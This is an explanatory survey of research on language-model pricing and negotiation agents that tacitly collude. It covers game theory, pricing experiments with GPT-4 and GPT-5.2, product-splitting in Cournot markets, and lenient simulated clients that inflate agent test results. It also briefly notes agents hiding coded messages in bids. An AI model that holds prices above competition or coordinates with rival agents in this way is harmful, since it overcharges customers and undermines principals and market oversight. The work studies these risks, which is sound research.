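# Tacit collusion among language-model agents in negotiations and with simulated clients

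## What counts as collusion when agents negotiate

Tacit collusion occurs when rivals compete less aggressively without agreeing to do so. Economists developed the idea for firms run by people, such as two petrol stations on the same road. It is now relevant to AI systems because companies use them to post prices, negotiate with suppliers and close sales, and developers test them against other AI systems that play the customer. Together, these systems can settle on terms that hurt a customer, an employer or the person running the test, even though nobody told them to.

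Suppose a hotel orders 200 mattresses every month and leaves the haggling to an agent. An agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that has a goal, a memory and the power to act, for example by posting a price or accepting an offer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes how such an agent works in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. The hotel is this agent's principal, the person or firm an agent acts for. Two manufacturers, A and B, sell through agents of their own.

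Each mattress costs 300 euros to make, and the hotel would pay up to 500. The hotel's agent gets an offer of 450 from A's agent, quotes it to B's agent, gets 430, and goes back to A. If the sellers compete, this continues until they reach the competitive price, or Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone in a single round. With two nearly identical mattresses, that price is not far above 300. If one company owned both factories, it would have no rival to undercut, and its agent could hold out for close to 500. This is the monopoly price, or cartel price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit.

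Collusion moves the outcome from the lower figure towards the higher one. Suppose A's agent cuts its price to 400 in January and B's agent matches it the same afternoon, so A wins no extra business and both earn less. In February A's agent stays at 450, and so does B's. By the summer both quote the hotel's agent 450 whatever it tries. Each seller's agent has only reacted to the other's prices. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals restrain competition by reacting to one another's conduct, with no agreement or message about it. If the two agents had agreed on 450 in a shared chat channel, it would be explicit collusion, in which rivals communicate and agree to restrain competition. In both cases the price is supracompetitive, meaning above the competitive level.

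Sellers can find it harder to react to each other when they haggle than when they post prices, because they may hear about a rival's offer only from the customer. A's agent may know B's offer only because the hotel's agent quoted it, and a buyer who bargains hard might quote an offer that B never made. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by letting each seller's agent see every price after every round, and they gave the agents no other way to communicate.

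That set-up makes it easy to distinguish tacit from explicit collusion, but doing so may be harder outside the laboratory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the usual distinction, based on whether the parties communicate, but warns that it may not hold for agents whose communication can look quite unlike ours. A price is a kind of message if the other side treats it as one. Whether competition law would find an agreement in such a case is a separate question. Agents might also hide coded messages in ordinary-looking text or bids, which is a different problem of secret communication.

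### The collusion index

To say how far a price has moved from competition towards a cartel, researchers need a market in which they can calculate both ends. Fish and colleagues took over a pricing game that economists had already used to study older learning programs, and Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use it too. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and in each round both set a price at the same time. Out of 100 potential customers, the number who buy from firm 1 is

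q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

The 2 is the product's quality. The 0.25 measures how different the two products are. The smaller it is, the faster customers leave the more expensive one. The 1 added in the denominator accounts for people who buy from neither firm. Firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

In this game the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. The competitive price stays well above the cost of 1 because the products differ, so a firm can charge a little more than its rival without losing all its customers. The formula implies that about 6 in 100 customers buy nothing at the competitive price, compared with about 27 in 100 at the monopoly price, where those who still buy pay nearly a third more.

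The collusion index places a price p between the competitive price p_N and the monopoly price p_M:

collusion index = (p − p_N) / (p_M − p_N)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the cartel price. In one of Tran and Yu's sessions, both agents charged 1.81, which gives an index of (1.81 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.337 / 0.452, or about 0.75. Their profits were closer to the cartel level than the index suggests. Each agent earned 1.47 times the competitive profit, compared with about 1.51 times at the full monopoly price. Profit is nearly flat around its peak, so sellers can earn most of a cartel's extra profit without charging the cartel price.

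Scores can exceed 1. In another session of the same experiment, both agents charged about 2.56, which scores 2.4, but earned only 0.61 times the competitive profit because they lost so many customers. A high score therefore does not prove that the sellers were clever, since it measures only the price and not how they arrived at it.

### Who loses

An agreement is collusion only if somebody outside it loses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which several actors depart together from rules or norms to gain an advantage at the expense of others. A hotel and a manufacturer that settle on a price of 410 have also reached an agreement, but this is ordinary business rather than collusion.

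Coordination among sellers does not always meet that test. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) combines a model of learning algorithms (not language models) with data from Amazon, and describes sellers' algorithms that coordinate on lower advertising bids. When searching takes shoppers a lot of time or effort, the savings on advertising lead to prices below the competitive level, and shoppers, sellers and the platform all benefit.

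Collusion among language-model agents can harm any of several parties. When the agents of rival sellers keep prices high, as in the mattress example, customers pay more and the sellers profit. Reid and colleagues point out that most failures of AI agents hurt the firm that deployed them, whereas this one hurts consumers and the integrity of the market. A manufacturer whose margins have improved has little reason to look for the cause.

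A platform and its sellers can also harm shoppers without coordinating. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market in which shoppers buy through their own AI agents. The platform controls the ranking, endorsements and decoy products that the agent sees, while the sellers write the product descriptions and place bids. Each adjusts its part to whatever sways the agent, and the combined harm in the model exceeds what either could do alone. The platform and the sellers never communicate, and they do not observe or react to each other's strategies. If tacit collusion requires rivals to react to one another, this does not quite qualify, and investigators applying competition rules that require evidence of coordination would find none.

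Sometimes the principals themselves lose. A buyer's or seller's reservation price is the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. Suppose the hotel's is 500 euros and manufacturer A's is 300. The 200 euros between them are the surplus, which a deal divides between the two principals. If the hotel's agent is too agreeable and settles at 480, the hotel loses money, but A gains exactly as much. So two soft agents that bargain over price alone can only shift money from one principal to the other. Both principals lose only if the agents also make some other mistake. They might drag the talks out, or they might split every term down the middle when the hotel cares most about delivery dates and the manufacturer about prompt payment, and so miss a trade that would have suited both.

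*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which deals with supply contracts, uses the equilibrium of a bargaining model with private information as a benchmark for sorting such cases. In that equilibrium, each side plays its best given what it can infer about the other. Researchers can use the benchmark to tell whether an agent created value, gave value to the counterparty, or destroyed it through delay or by accepting terms worse than no deal. Most economists would call all this bad bargaining. It counts as collusion only under a wider definition like that of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which covers any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, even where the systems had no competing interests to overcome.

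Developers often test a service or sales agent on a simulated client, a language model that plays the customer. If the client is too easy, the agent passes and anyone who relies on the result is misled. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong, and models acting as judges often gave kinder ratings than people did. Results also depend on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the tested agent fixed and changed only the customer model; the agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in that role. "Collusion" is a loose word for this because nobody profits the way a cartel does, but as in the market cases, an outsider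 is harmed because two models get along too easily.

### Three causes of one high price

Two sellers' agents might charge 1.81 when the competitive price is 1.47 for at least three reasons, and researchers disagree about whether all of them count as collusion. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Tran and Yu require enforcement, meaning that rivals respond in a way that makes undercutting the high price unprofitable. The broad definition is suited to finding out whether customers overpay, but anyone trying to fix the problem needs the narrow one, or at least needs to know the cause, because different causes call for different remedies.

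One possibility is that each agent keeps its price up to avoid punishment. The other agent would match any cut, and over enough rounds the loss would outweigh the quick gain. The pair at 1.81 looks like an example. Both agents ran on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and one agent's written plan aimed to preserve a stable price of 1.81. When Tran and Yu made one agent cut its price by 10% in a copy of that market, the other matched the cut in full. This is thin evidence for a general tendency, though, because only two of the eight sessions with the model settled at cartel-like prices.

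A high price can also come from a habit that copies of one model share. Two firms that rent the same model may both price high even though neither responds to the other. Tran and Yu trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that always copied its last price. High prices are profitable against such a rival, and the model learned to charge them. Paired with a copy of itself, it charged twice its cost, and each copy earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would. But when one copy cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond, and the copy that made the cut earned more. Since nothing deterred price cuts, the high price would presumably last only until a competitor with different software entered the market.

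A model trained through self-play, against copies of itself, learned a similar habit in a simulated trading market. It placed orders exactly equal to the asset value given in its instructions. In one version of the market, this rule earned cartel-level profits, but the model placed the same orders when it traded alone and had no one to collude with.

Agents may also set high prices because they have misread the market. Mistral-7B, another small model, averaged 0.75 on the index in Tran and Yu's version of the pricing game, the same score as the pair at 1.81. Tran and Yu then multiplied every price and cost by ten. This is equivalent to a change of currency, so agents in any equilibrium, collusive or competitive, would score as before, but the index fell to 0.09. The agents had anchored on the size of the numbers rather than on demand for the product, and when one cut its price, the other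 barely reacted. Such agents overcharge customers by mistake, which a different prompt or better information about demand might correct. Hiding the sellers' prices from each other, an obvious remedy for the pair at 1.81, would probably do very little.

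## Theory: how high prices hold without an agreement

A seller that could win more business by cutting its price may still keep the price high if it expects to face the same rival again. Suppose the hotel also buys a crate of soap every month from one of two suppliers. Each crate costs the supplier 60 euros, and the hotel will pay up to 100. If both suppliers ask 100, the hotel picks one at random, so on average each wins half the orders and makes a profit of 20 euros a month.

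If there were only one order, a price of 100 would not last. A supplier that asked 99 would win for certain and earn 39 instead of an expected 20. Its rival would have the same incentive, and both would end up asking little more than 60. Monthly orders give the rival a chance to respond. Suppose each supplier asks 100 as long as both have always done so, and 60 forever after any cut. A supplier that undercuts would then earn about 40 once and nothing afterwards.

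Whether the cut is worth it depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of one euro earned next month. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work through a case like this. Holding firm is worth

20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20 / (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth 40. Holding firm therefore pays if 20/(1 − δ) ≥ 40, which means δ ≥ 1/2. With n suppliers, each one's share of the profit shrinks to 40/n, while an undercut still brings in the whole 40. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, or 0.67 for three suppliers and 0.9 for ten. Unequal shares make matters worse. A supplier that wins only 30% of the orders in a two-supplier market needs a δ of at least 0.7, so the smaller supplier is the likelier one to break ranks.

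Judged by interest rates alone, these thresholds look easy to meet. A firm that borrows at 10% a year values a euro received next month at about 0.99 euros today, which is enough to sustain a cartel of a hundred firms. But δ also depends on the chance that the high prices will end anyway, because the hotel changes its soap or a new supplier enters. If that chance is 30% each month, δ falls to about 0.69, and at most three suppliers could hold the price at 100. A language-model agent has no interest rate from which to derive δ, so any patience it has must come from its instructions and from how far ahead it plans. The sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), for example, have the goal of maximising discounted profit over an unknown number of periods, which lets an experimenter vary their patience.

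The rival must also be willing to carry out the punishment. It would be willing to drop to 60, because a supplier whose competitor already asks 60 cannot make a profit at any price. Harsher punishments deter more but also cost the punisher money. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival's vessels. A firm would do that only if it expected to earn the money back later.

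### Secret discounts

The argument so far assumes that each supplier sees the other's asking price. In a negotiation it usually doesn't, and it can infer very little from losing an order, since it loses half of them even when the other supplier hasn't undercut it. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats secret price cuts as the central difficulty for colluding firms, because they cannot see one another's discounts and have to infer them from who is buying from whom.

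Suppose the rival discovers a secret cut with probability q, perhaps because somebody at the hotel mentions it. If it does, it drops to 60 for good. If it doesn't, the next month begins as though nothing had happened. Write V for the value of holding firm, which is 20/(1 − δ) as before. A supplier that cuts once and then goes back to 100 gets

40 + (1 − q) × δ × V

because it keeps its future profits only if the cut stays secret. Holding firm pays if V is at least this much. Putting in the value of V and multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)/20 gives

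1 ≥ 2(1 − δ) + (1 − q)δ

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). A supplier that planned to cut every month until its rival found out would face the same threshold. If discovery is certain, the threshold is 1/2 again. It rises to 0.8 when q is 0.25 and to about 0.91 when q is 0.1. More suppliers push it up further, to (n − 1)/(n − 1 + q), so three of them with a q of 0.1 would need a δ above 0.95.

The suppliers could punish bad results without first discovering a price cut. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) models firms that cannot observe one another's output and see only a market price, which also moves with random changes in demand. Whenever that price falls below a trigger level, they all start a price war of limited length. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still recur because cheating would be profitable without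 them. The soap suppliers would likewise sometimes punish each other when nobody had cheated. A supplier might treat five lost orders in a row as proof of a secret cut, but even with an honest rival, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of losing all five orders in a given five-month stretch.

Punishment is therefore harder for sellers' agents in private negotiations than with posted prices. Private deals also hide the resulting prices from outsiders. Anyone can collect posted prices and notice that two shops' prices have risen together, but a hotel that pays 95 in a private deal knows only what sellers told its own agent. On this reasoning, collusion should be less common in negotiations than with posted prices, and harder to spot where it does occur.

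The buyer affects q when it quotes one supplier's offer to the other, because this also reveals any price cut. Stigler observed the same effect in public tenders, where officials open sealed bids and read out every bidder's price, which gives a cartel an ideal way to detect cheating. If the buyer invented offers, its quotes would be less reliable evidence of a cut, but it would lose some credibility.

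### Learning from regret

The soap suppliers keep to 100 because they look ahead. Much simpler pricing programs only look back at what they could have earned, and economists and computer scientists judge them by a quantity called regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the two main versions. Ordinary regret compares a seller's actual profit with what the best single fixed price would have earned over the same months. Swap regret is stricter. It takes each price the seller used, looks only at the months in which the seller used it, and asks whether some other price would have done better in those months. If u(p, r) is the profit from asking p while the rival asks r, then over T months

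regret = (1/T) × [ max over p of Σ u(p, rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ) ]

swap regret = (1/T) × [ max over π of Σ u(π(pₜ), rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ) ]

where π is any rule that replaces each price with another. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the first quantity shrinks to zero (or below) over time whatever the rival does, and a no-swap-regret algorithm guarantees the same for the second. Both calculations leave the rival's past prices as they were. They ignore the possibility that the rival would have reacted.

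The difference between regret and swap regret matters a good deal for prices. Suppose the two soap suppliers always ask the same price, which is 70 in half of the months, 80 in a quarter and 100 in the remaining quarter. Each earns 10 euros a month on average. Neither could have earned more by keeping to one fixed price. A price just under 70 wins every order at a margin of nearly 10, one just under 80 wins half the orders at nearly 20, and one just under 100 wins a quarter of them at nearly 40, so all three earn slightly less than 10 a month on average. Neither supplier therefore has any regret, although the hotel pays 80 on average for something that costs 60. But both have plenty of swap regret, because in the months when they asked 100, a price of 99 would have earned 39 instead of 20.

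Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, prove two results for markets in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Some pairs of no-regret learners can keep prices high under any ordinary demand curve, but any pair of no-swap-regret learners drives the price down to about cost. When a seller charges a high price and its rival charges the same or less, the seller could always have earned more by swapping that price for a lower one, and this stops being true only when prices are near cost.

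These proofs show only that high prices between no-regret learners are possible, and such prices may be unusual. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) ran two standard no-regret algorithms in the kind of market that Fish and colleagues used, and both settled at the competitive price. They then identified a broad class of learners that must end up close to that price. A learner belongs to this class if it stops using any price that has almost always earned less than some other price. The class includes no-swap-regret learners and many common algorithms that lack that guarantee.

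A learner with memory can still belong to this class. Nisan and Zerah show that it can keep separate records for each of its rival's last prices and still not collude. Counting future profit makes the difference. Q-learning, the older trial-and-error method behind the best-known experiments on algorithmic collusion, values each price partly by the profits that follow it, so it can learn that a price cut brings in money now but leads to a price war later. A language-model agent told to maximise long-run profit can presumably make the same connection, in which case the reassuring theorems don't cover it.

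### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that competent sellers can keep prices high without threats, so a regulator could not prevent this just by banning algorithms that make them. In the paper's model, one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm, and the other chooses the strategy that earns it the most against that algorithm. The second seller may do very well even with a strategy that ignores its rival.

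Suppose the second supplier in the soap market draws its price at random every month, choosing 70 with probability one half and 80 or 100 with probability one quarter each. The first supplier's algorithm learns the best reply by experience. On average, asking 69 earns it 9 euros a month, 79 earns 9.50 and 99 earns 9.75, so it settles on 99. It then wins the order whenever the second supplier draws 100. The second supplier wins in all other months and earns an average of 10 euros a month. The hotel pays nearly 80 on average, even though the second supplier cannot react to anything and the first is only maximizing its own profit. With a better choice of random prices, the average reaches about 89, which is 74% of the way from cost to the most the hotel would pay, and the two suppliers share the gain about equally.

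When the first seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, a suitable pair of this kind is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, so neither seller could earn more by switching to a different one. The result depends on commitment. A supplier that saw its rival asking 99 every month would be tempted to ask 98 every month, and resisting is more profitable only because the learning algorithm would soon lower its price too.

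Maiti and colleagues likewise find that, in the same setting, prices can stay high when one of the two sellers is a no-swap-regret learner and the other meets only the weaker no-regret standard. With three or more sellers, two no-swap-regret learners are enough to bring the price down, even if the others meet only the weaker standard.

Researchers disagree about whether a high price of this sort counts as collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose vanishing swap regret as the definition of non-collusive pricing, partly because any seller can satisfy it whatever its rivals do. The supplier with random prices would fail this test because it could have won the order with 98 in the months when it asked 100. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Hartline would ban pricing algorithms that lack the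 guarantee, but he doesn't count this case as collusion because he thinks collusion has to involve both sides. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, is less sure that a rule could specify what to ban. He told the magazine that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal.

The weaker standard would be a poor substitute. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove that an opponent can manipulate some ordinary no-regret sellers into charging prices above the competitive level. They also found that a seller can pass their own test by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are.

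### One seller that defects

High prices among many sellers can be fragile. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, start with N AI agents whose long-run strategies form an equilibrium, in which the price may be at its maximum. One seller then switches off its agent and sets prices by hand, which the paper models as following a simple no-regret rule.

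Suppose ten soap suppliers share the market at a price of 100 and each earns 4 euros a month. Their strategies are in equilibrium, which means none of them can do noticeably better by switching to another, so a supplier that defects by adopting the no-regret rule still earns no more than about 4. But the rule guarantees it roughly as much as the best fixed price would have earned. If the other nine usually stayed near 100, a fixed price of 90 would have earned close to 30 a month. The other nine must therefore respond to the defection by pricing low much of the time, and these punishments bring down the market price.

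When the maximum price is 1 and costs are zero, the market price after one seller defects is at most of the order of (1 + ln N)/N, where N is the number of sellers. For ten sellers that is 0.33, or about 73 euros for a crate of soap. For two sellers it is 0.85, or 94 euros, so a lone defector may lower the price very little in the two-seller markets that most of this theory describes. Additional defectors can lower it much more. With M defectors the price is at most about M/e^(M−1), which is 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five, however the remaining agents behave.

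The single-defector result applies when the defector was earning no more than the median profit. Collina and colleagues construct a market in which the most profitable seller defects and the price stays high, because the other sellers keep one another's prices high with threats that never constrained the defector. More important for language models, the result assumes that the agents stick to strategies chosen before anyone defected. If they know who has defected and can settle into a new equilibrium in response, the price can stay near the maximum with any number of sellers. An agent that rereads the price history and makes a new plan every round seems closer to this case, so one stubborn human in the market may be less of a safeguard than the single-defector result suggests.

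### Copies of one model

Copies of one language model can share a pricing habit, as Tran and Yu's small model did. They can also share a price floor because they interpret their instructions the same way. Suppose both soap suppliers rent the same model and tell their agents to sell at a healthy margin, without naming a minimum price. Each agent has to turn that instruction into a number. The copies have the same training, nearly the same instructions and the same cost, so they may well arrive at the same number, say 85. The hotel's agent uses each supplier's offer to press the other for a lower price, and both refuse to go below 85. Neither agent has considered what the other will do, and either supplier could offer 84 and earn 24 euros a month instead of an average of 12.50.

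The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who need to match one another's choices without talking often pick an option that stands out, known as a focal point (*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, 2026). A round number such as 90 could be a focal point for sellers trying to match prices. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that focal points become harder to find as firms become more numerous and less alike. Copies of one model largely avoid this difficulty because they can choose the same figure without trying to match.

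Copies that learn from experience can also make the same mistake. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues summarise a 2021 result by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which two identical pricing algorithms with no randomness always try lower prices at the same time. Neither gets data on what it would earn by being the cheaper one, so both learn that price cuts are unprofitable.

### From possible prices to actual ones

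Once δ reaches 1/2, the two soap suppliers can sustain a price of 100. The same threat can also sustain 90, 75 or 61, and going back to plain competition is an equilibrium too. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory identifies an industry's possible equilibria without predicting which one will emerge. A threshold such as 0.8 is therefore a condition for a high price to last, not the probability that two agents will reach that price. The theorems on regret have a similar limit. Maiti and colleagues point out that their high-price result shows only that suitable learners exist, and that predicting a particular learner's behavior requires assumptions about how it explores and updates its prices.

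The same algorithm can lead to different prices in the same market. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulated two sellers that estimated demand from their own sales alone, as if they had no competitor, while testing small random price changes. In three runs that differed only in random noise, one ended near the competitive price, one near the cartel price and one in between. But when the sellers kept experimenting enough, prices converged to the competitive level. In mixed markets, a seller that took its competitors' prices into account earned more than one that ignored them.

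## Experiments: pricing agents that cannot talk

The theory of repeated games gives a range of prices that two sellers could sustain. Economists let pricing programs compete in simulated markets to find out which prices they reach. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning programs and the pricing game in which the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925.

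Each program chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It remembered only the two prices of the period before. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and the program kept a table with a value for every price in every situation, 3,375 entries in all. After each period it updated the entry it had just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this period + δ × best value in the next situation)

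Here α is the learning rate, the weight given to the latest experience, and δ is the discount factor, set to 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first and did so less often over time. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred prices for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average.

By then the sellers' profits were 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although nobody had told the programs to collude. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and then both gradually returned to the old prices. Programs with no memory, which could not punish a cut, priced more or less competitively. When the discount factor δ was 0.35 instead of 0.95, the profit gain fell from more than 80% to 16%. These results fit the textbook account, in which the prospect of a price war keeps prices high.

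It was less clear that any firm would use such a program. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 97 years to get through 850,000 periods, many of them at random prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. The newer learning methods in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) are faster and can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, but that is still almost six years of hourly prices. They also learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. A language model needs no training in the market, so a firm can rent one and have it set prices the same day.

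### The same market with language models

Fish and colleagues had language-model agents play the same game in runs of 300 periods. In each period an agent reads its instructions, its cost per unit and a price above which, according to the prompt, no customer would buy. It also reads both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods. The prompt does not give the demand formula or reveal that the competitor is a program.

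The agent also gets two files that it wrote in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. It responds with its observations, a new version of each file and a price. The files matter because each call to the model otherwise starts afresh. When Fish and colleagues made an agent the only seller in the market, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with the files and in only 6 of 12 without them.

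The paper includes part of one session as an illustration. The agent opened at 1.50 against a rival at 3.75 and sold to 88 of the 100 customers. After some erratic moves, both prices were 1.85 in the eighth period and 1.80 in the ninth. The agent then earned 32.66 a period, compared with the 22.29 it would have earned under competition. In its notes, the agent recommended charging 0.25 to 0.50 less than its rival and did not mention coordinating with anyone.

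Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 for their main experiment, in late 2023 and early 2024. They had first tested five models as monopolists, reasoning that a model that could not price well alone would be of little use against a rival. Only GPT-4 found the right price in all three runs. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once objecting that its advice might manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers.

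Fish and colleagues told every agent that its top priority was long-run profit, then continued the instructions in one of two ways. The profit wording repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The undercutting wording encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each wording, giving both sellers the same one, and measured prices and profits over the last 50 periods.

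Both wordings led to prices and profits above the competitive level. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.69, which corresponds to a collusion index of 0.48. With the profit wording, prices were higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the most a cartel could earn. The undercutting wording gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor typically increases sales, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20 under either wording.

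| Setting | Runs | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | – | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 21 | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording, earlier profit preferred | 12 | 1.69 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 21 | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly benchmark | – | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The third row of the table shows a test of whether impatient sellers compete harder, as theory predicts. Fish and colleagues told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Prices hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often as before, so a firm can't rely on such an instruction to lower its agent's prices. The result doesn't refute the theory, because the instruction named no discount rate and even a very patient seller prefers earlier profit.

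In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit wording with a newer model, GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. Prices were again well above the competitive level, but profits were only about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, lower than GPT-4's with the same instructions. Results also varied a good deal between runs. The median price was 1.72, below the average, while the median profit was 29.19, above the average. A few runs with prices so high that the sellers drove away their own customers would produce this pattern. Fish and colleagues did not repeat the undercutting wording with GPT-5.2, so the evidence for the effect of the wording comes only from GPT-4.

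Both sellers in the main experiment also used identical agents. When one agent had the profit wording and the other had the undercutting wording, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent earned more. The other agent charged less than it would have against a copy of itself. A firm that tested different prompts would therefore have a reason to abandon the profit wording if its rival used it. Near-monopoly prices might not last long among such firms, and are more likely to last where firms use a ready-made prompt without changing it.

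In this very simple market, there are only two sellers, costs never change, no new seller enters, and customers follow one smooth formula. Prices stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and, in a separate test, when they made one product better than the other. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs colluded less as the number of competitors rose, though still substantially with three or four. Later experiments with language models vary the number of sellers and mix different models.

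Fish and colleagues also tried an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth v to both. If they compete, both bid v and neither makes a profit. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below v and earned 0.115v each on average, which implies that the auctioneer received only about 0.77v. Agents told instead that higher bids win more often earned an average of 0.006v. Each prompt had 12 runs, all from March 2024. A hotel that invites sealed bids from its suppliers holds the same sort of auction in reverse, so this result is closer to procurement than the pricing game is.

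### Plans about price wars

Fish and colleagues looked in the agents' written plans for the reasons behind their prices. The plans from the main experiment contain 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mention a price war. Of those, 221 are about avoiding one, and about 60% of these 221 come from agents with the profit wording. That is a small number of sentences to explain 42 sessions, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determines its price.

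To check whether such sentences affect prices, they reset sessions to an early period and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, taken from another session. They also emptied the insights file, in case it contradicted the new plan. Then they let the agent choose its price again. Repeating this with three sentences, 42 sessions, two agents and 12 periods gave 3,024 new prices. On average, these were 0.039 higher than the originals, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

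When Fish and colleagues emptied the insights file in the same way but used sentences about undercutting the competitor, prices fell by 0.038. The content of the sentences therefore clearly matters, and emptying the file does not by itself explain why prices rose with the sentences about price wars. Those sentences raised prices more for agents with the undercutting wording (0.058) than for agents with the profit wording (0.020), which suggests that the profit wording had already made agents cautious without their writing it down. All these resets were in periods 2 to 13, so they show how a plan changes a price early on, but are weaker evidence about what holds up a price that settled 200 periods later.

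Fish and colleagues also measured how the agents responded to each other from period 101 onwards. When a rival charged 0.10 less than usual, an agent with the profit wording charged about 0.01 less in the next period. About half of any change in its own price carried over from one period to the next. An agent with the undercutting wording responded to the same cut by charging about 0.002 less. They describe this pattern as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments that is steeper under the profit wording.

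This punishment is very mild. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single period. By the demand formula, it earns about 2.8 more in that period. If the other seller responded as the averages suggest, the first would lose about 1.1 in total over later periods, so the cut would be profitable. But the averages come from ordinary price fluctuations, and an agent might react much more strongly to a large or lasting cut. We can't tell from the record unless somebody makes such a cut.

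### Sellers that divide the products

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's way. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied this in a market where firms choose how much to make and the price follows from the total, which economists call Cournot competition. Two firms could each make two products, A and B. For each product the price was

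price = 100 − (total quantity) / 2

In the main version, the first firm could make A for 40 and B for 50, and the second firm the reverse. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In each round they could see the previous 15 rounds, but not the rival's profit. They also kept files of plans and insights, like the agents in Fish and colleagues' study.

If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm has one product to itself, it makes 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800. Lin and colleagues measured the harm by consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. A perfect split would reduce it to 0.67 of its competitive level. In a run with OpenAI's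 GPT-4.1 that they present as representative, each product ended up with a single maker and consumer surplus was 0.73 of its competitive level.

Some of this is ordinary specialisation, since each firm kept the product it could make more cheaply. But firms also split the products in a run where the costs were 49 and 50, which left very little reason to specialise. Lin and colleagues tested six models from four companies, always pairing a model with itself. Many divided the products, but only a few also held back production enough to harm customers. The newest models date from 2025.

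The prompt may have contributed to this result. It included advice that making very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified if this increased profit, especially when costs were high. An agent that followed this advice would make little or none of its high-cost product, even without considering its rival.

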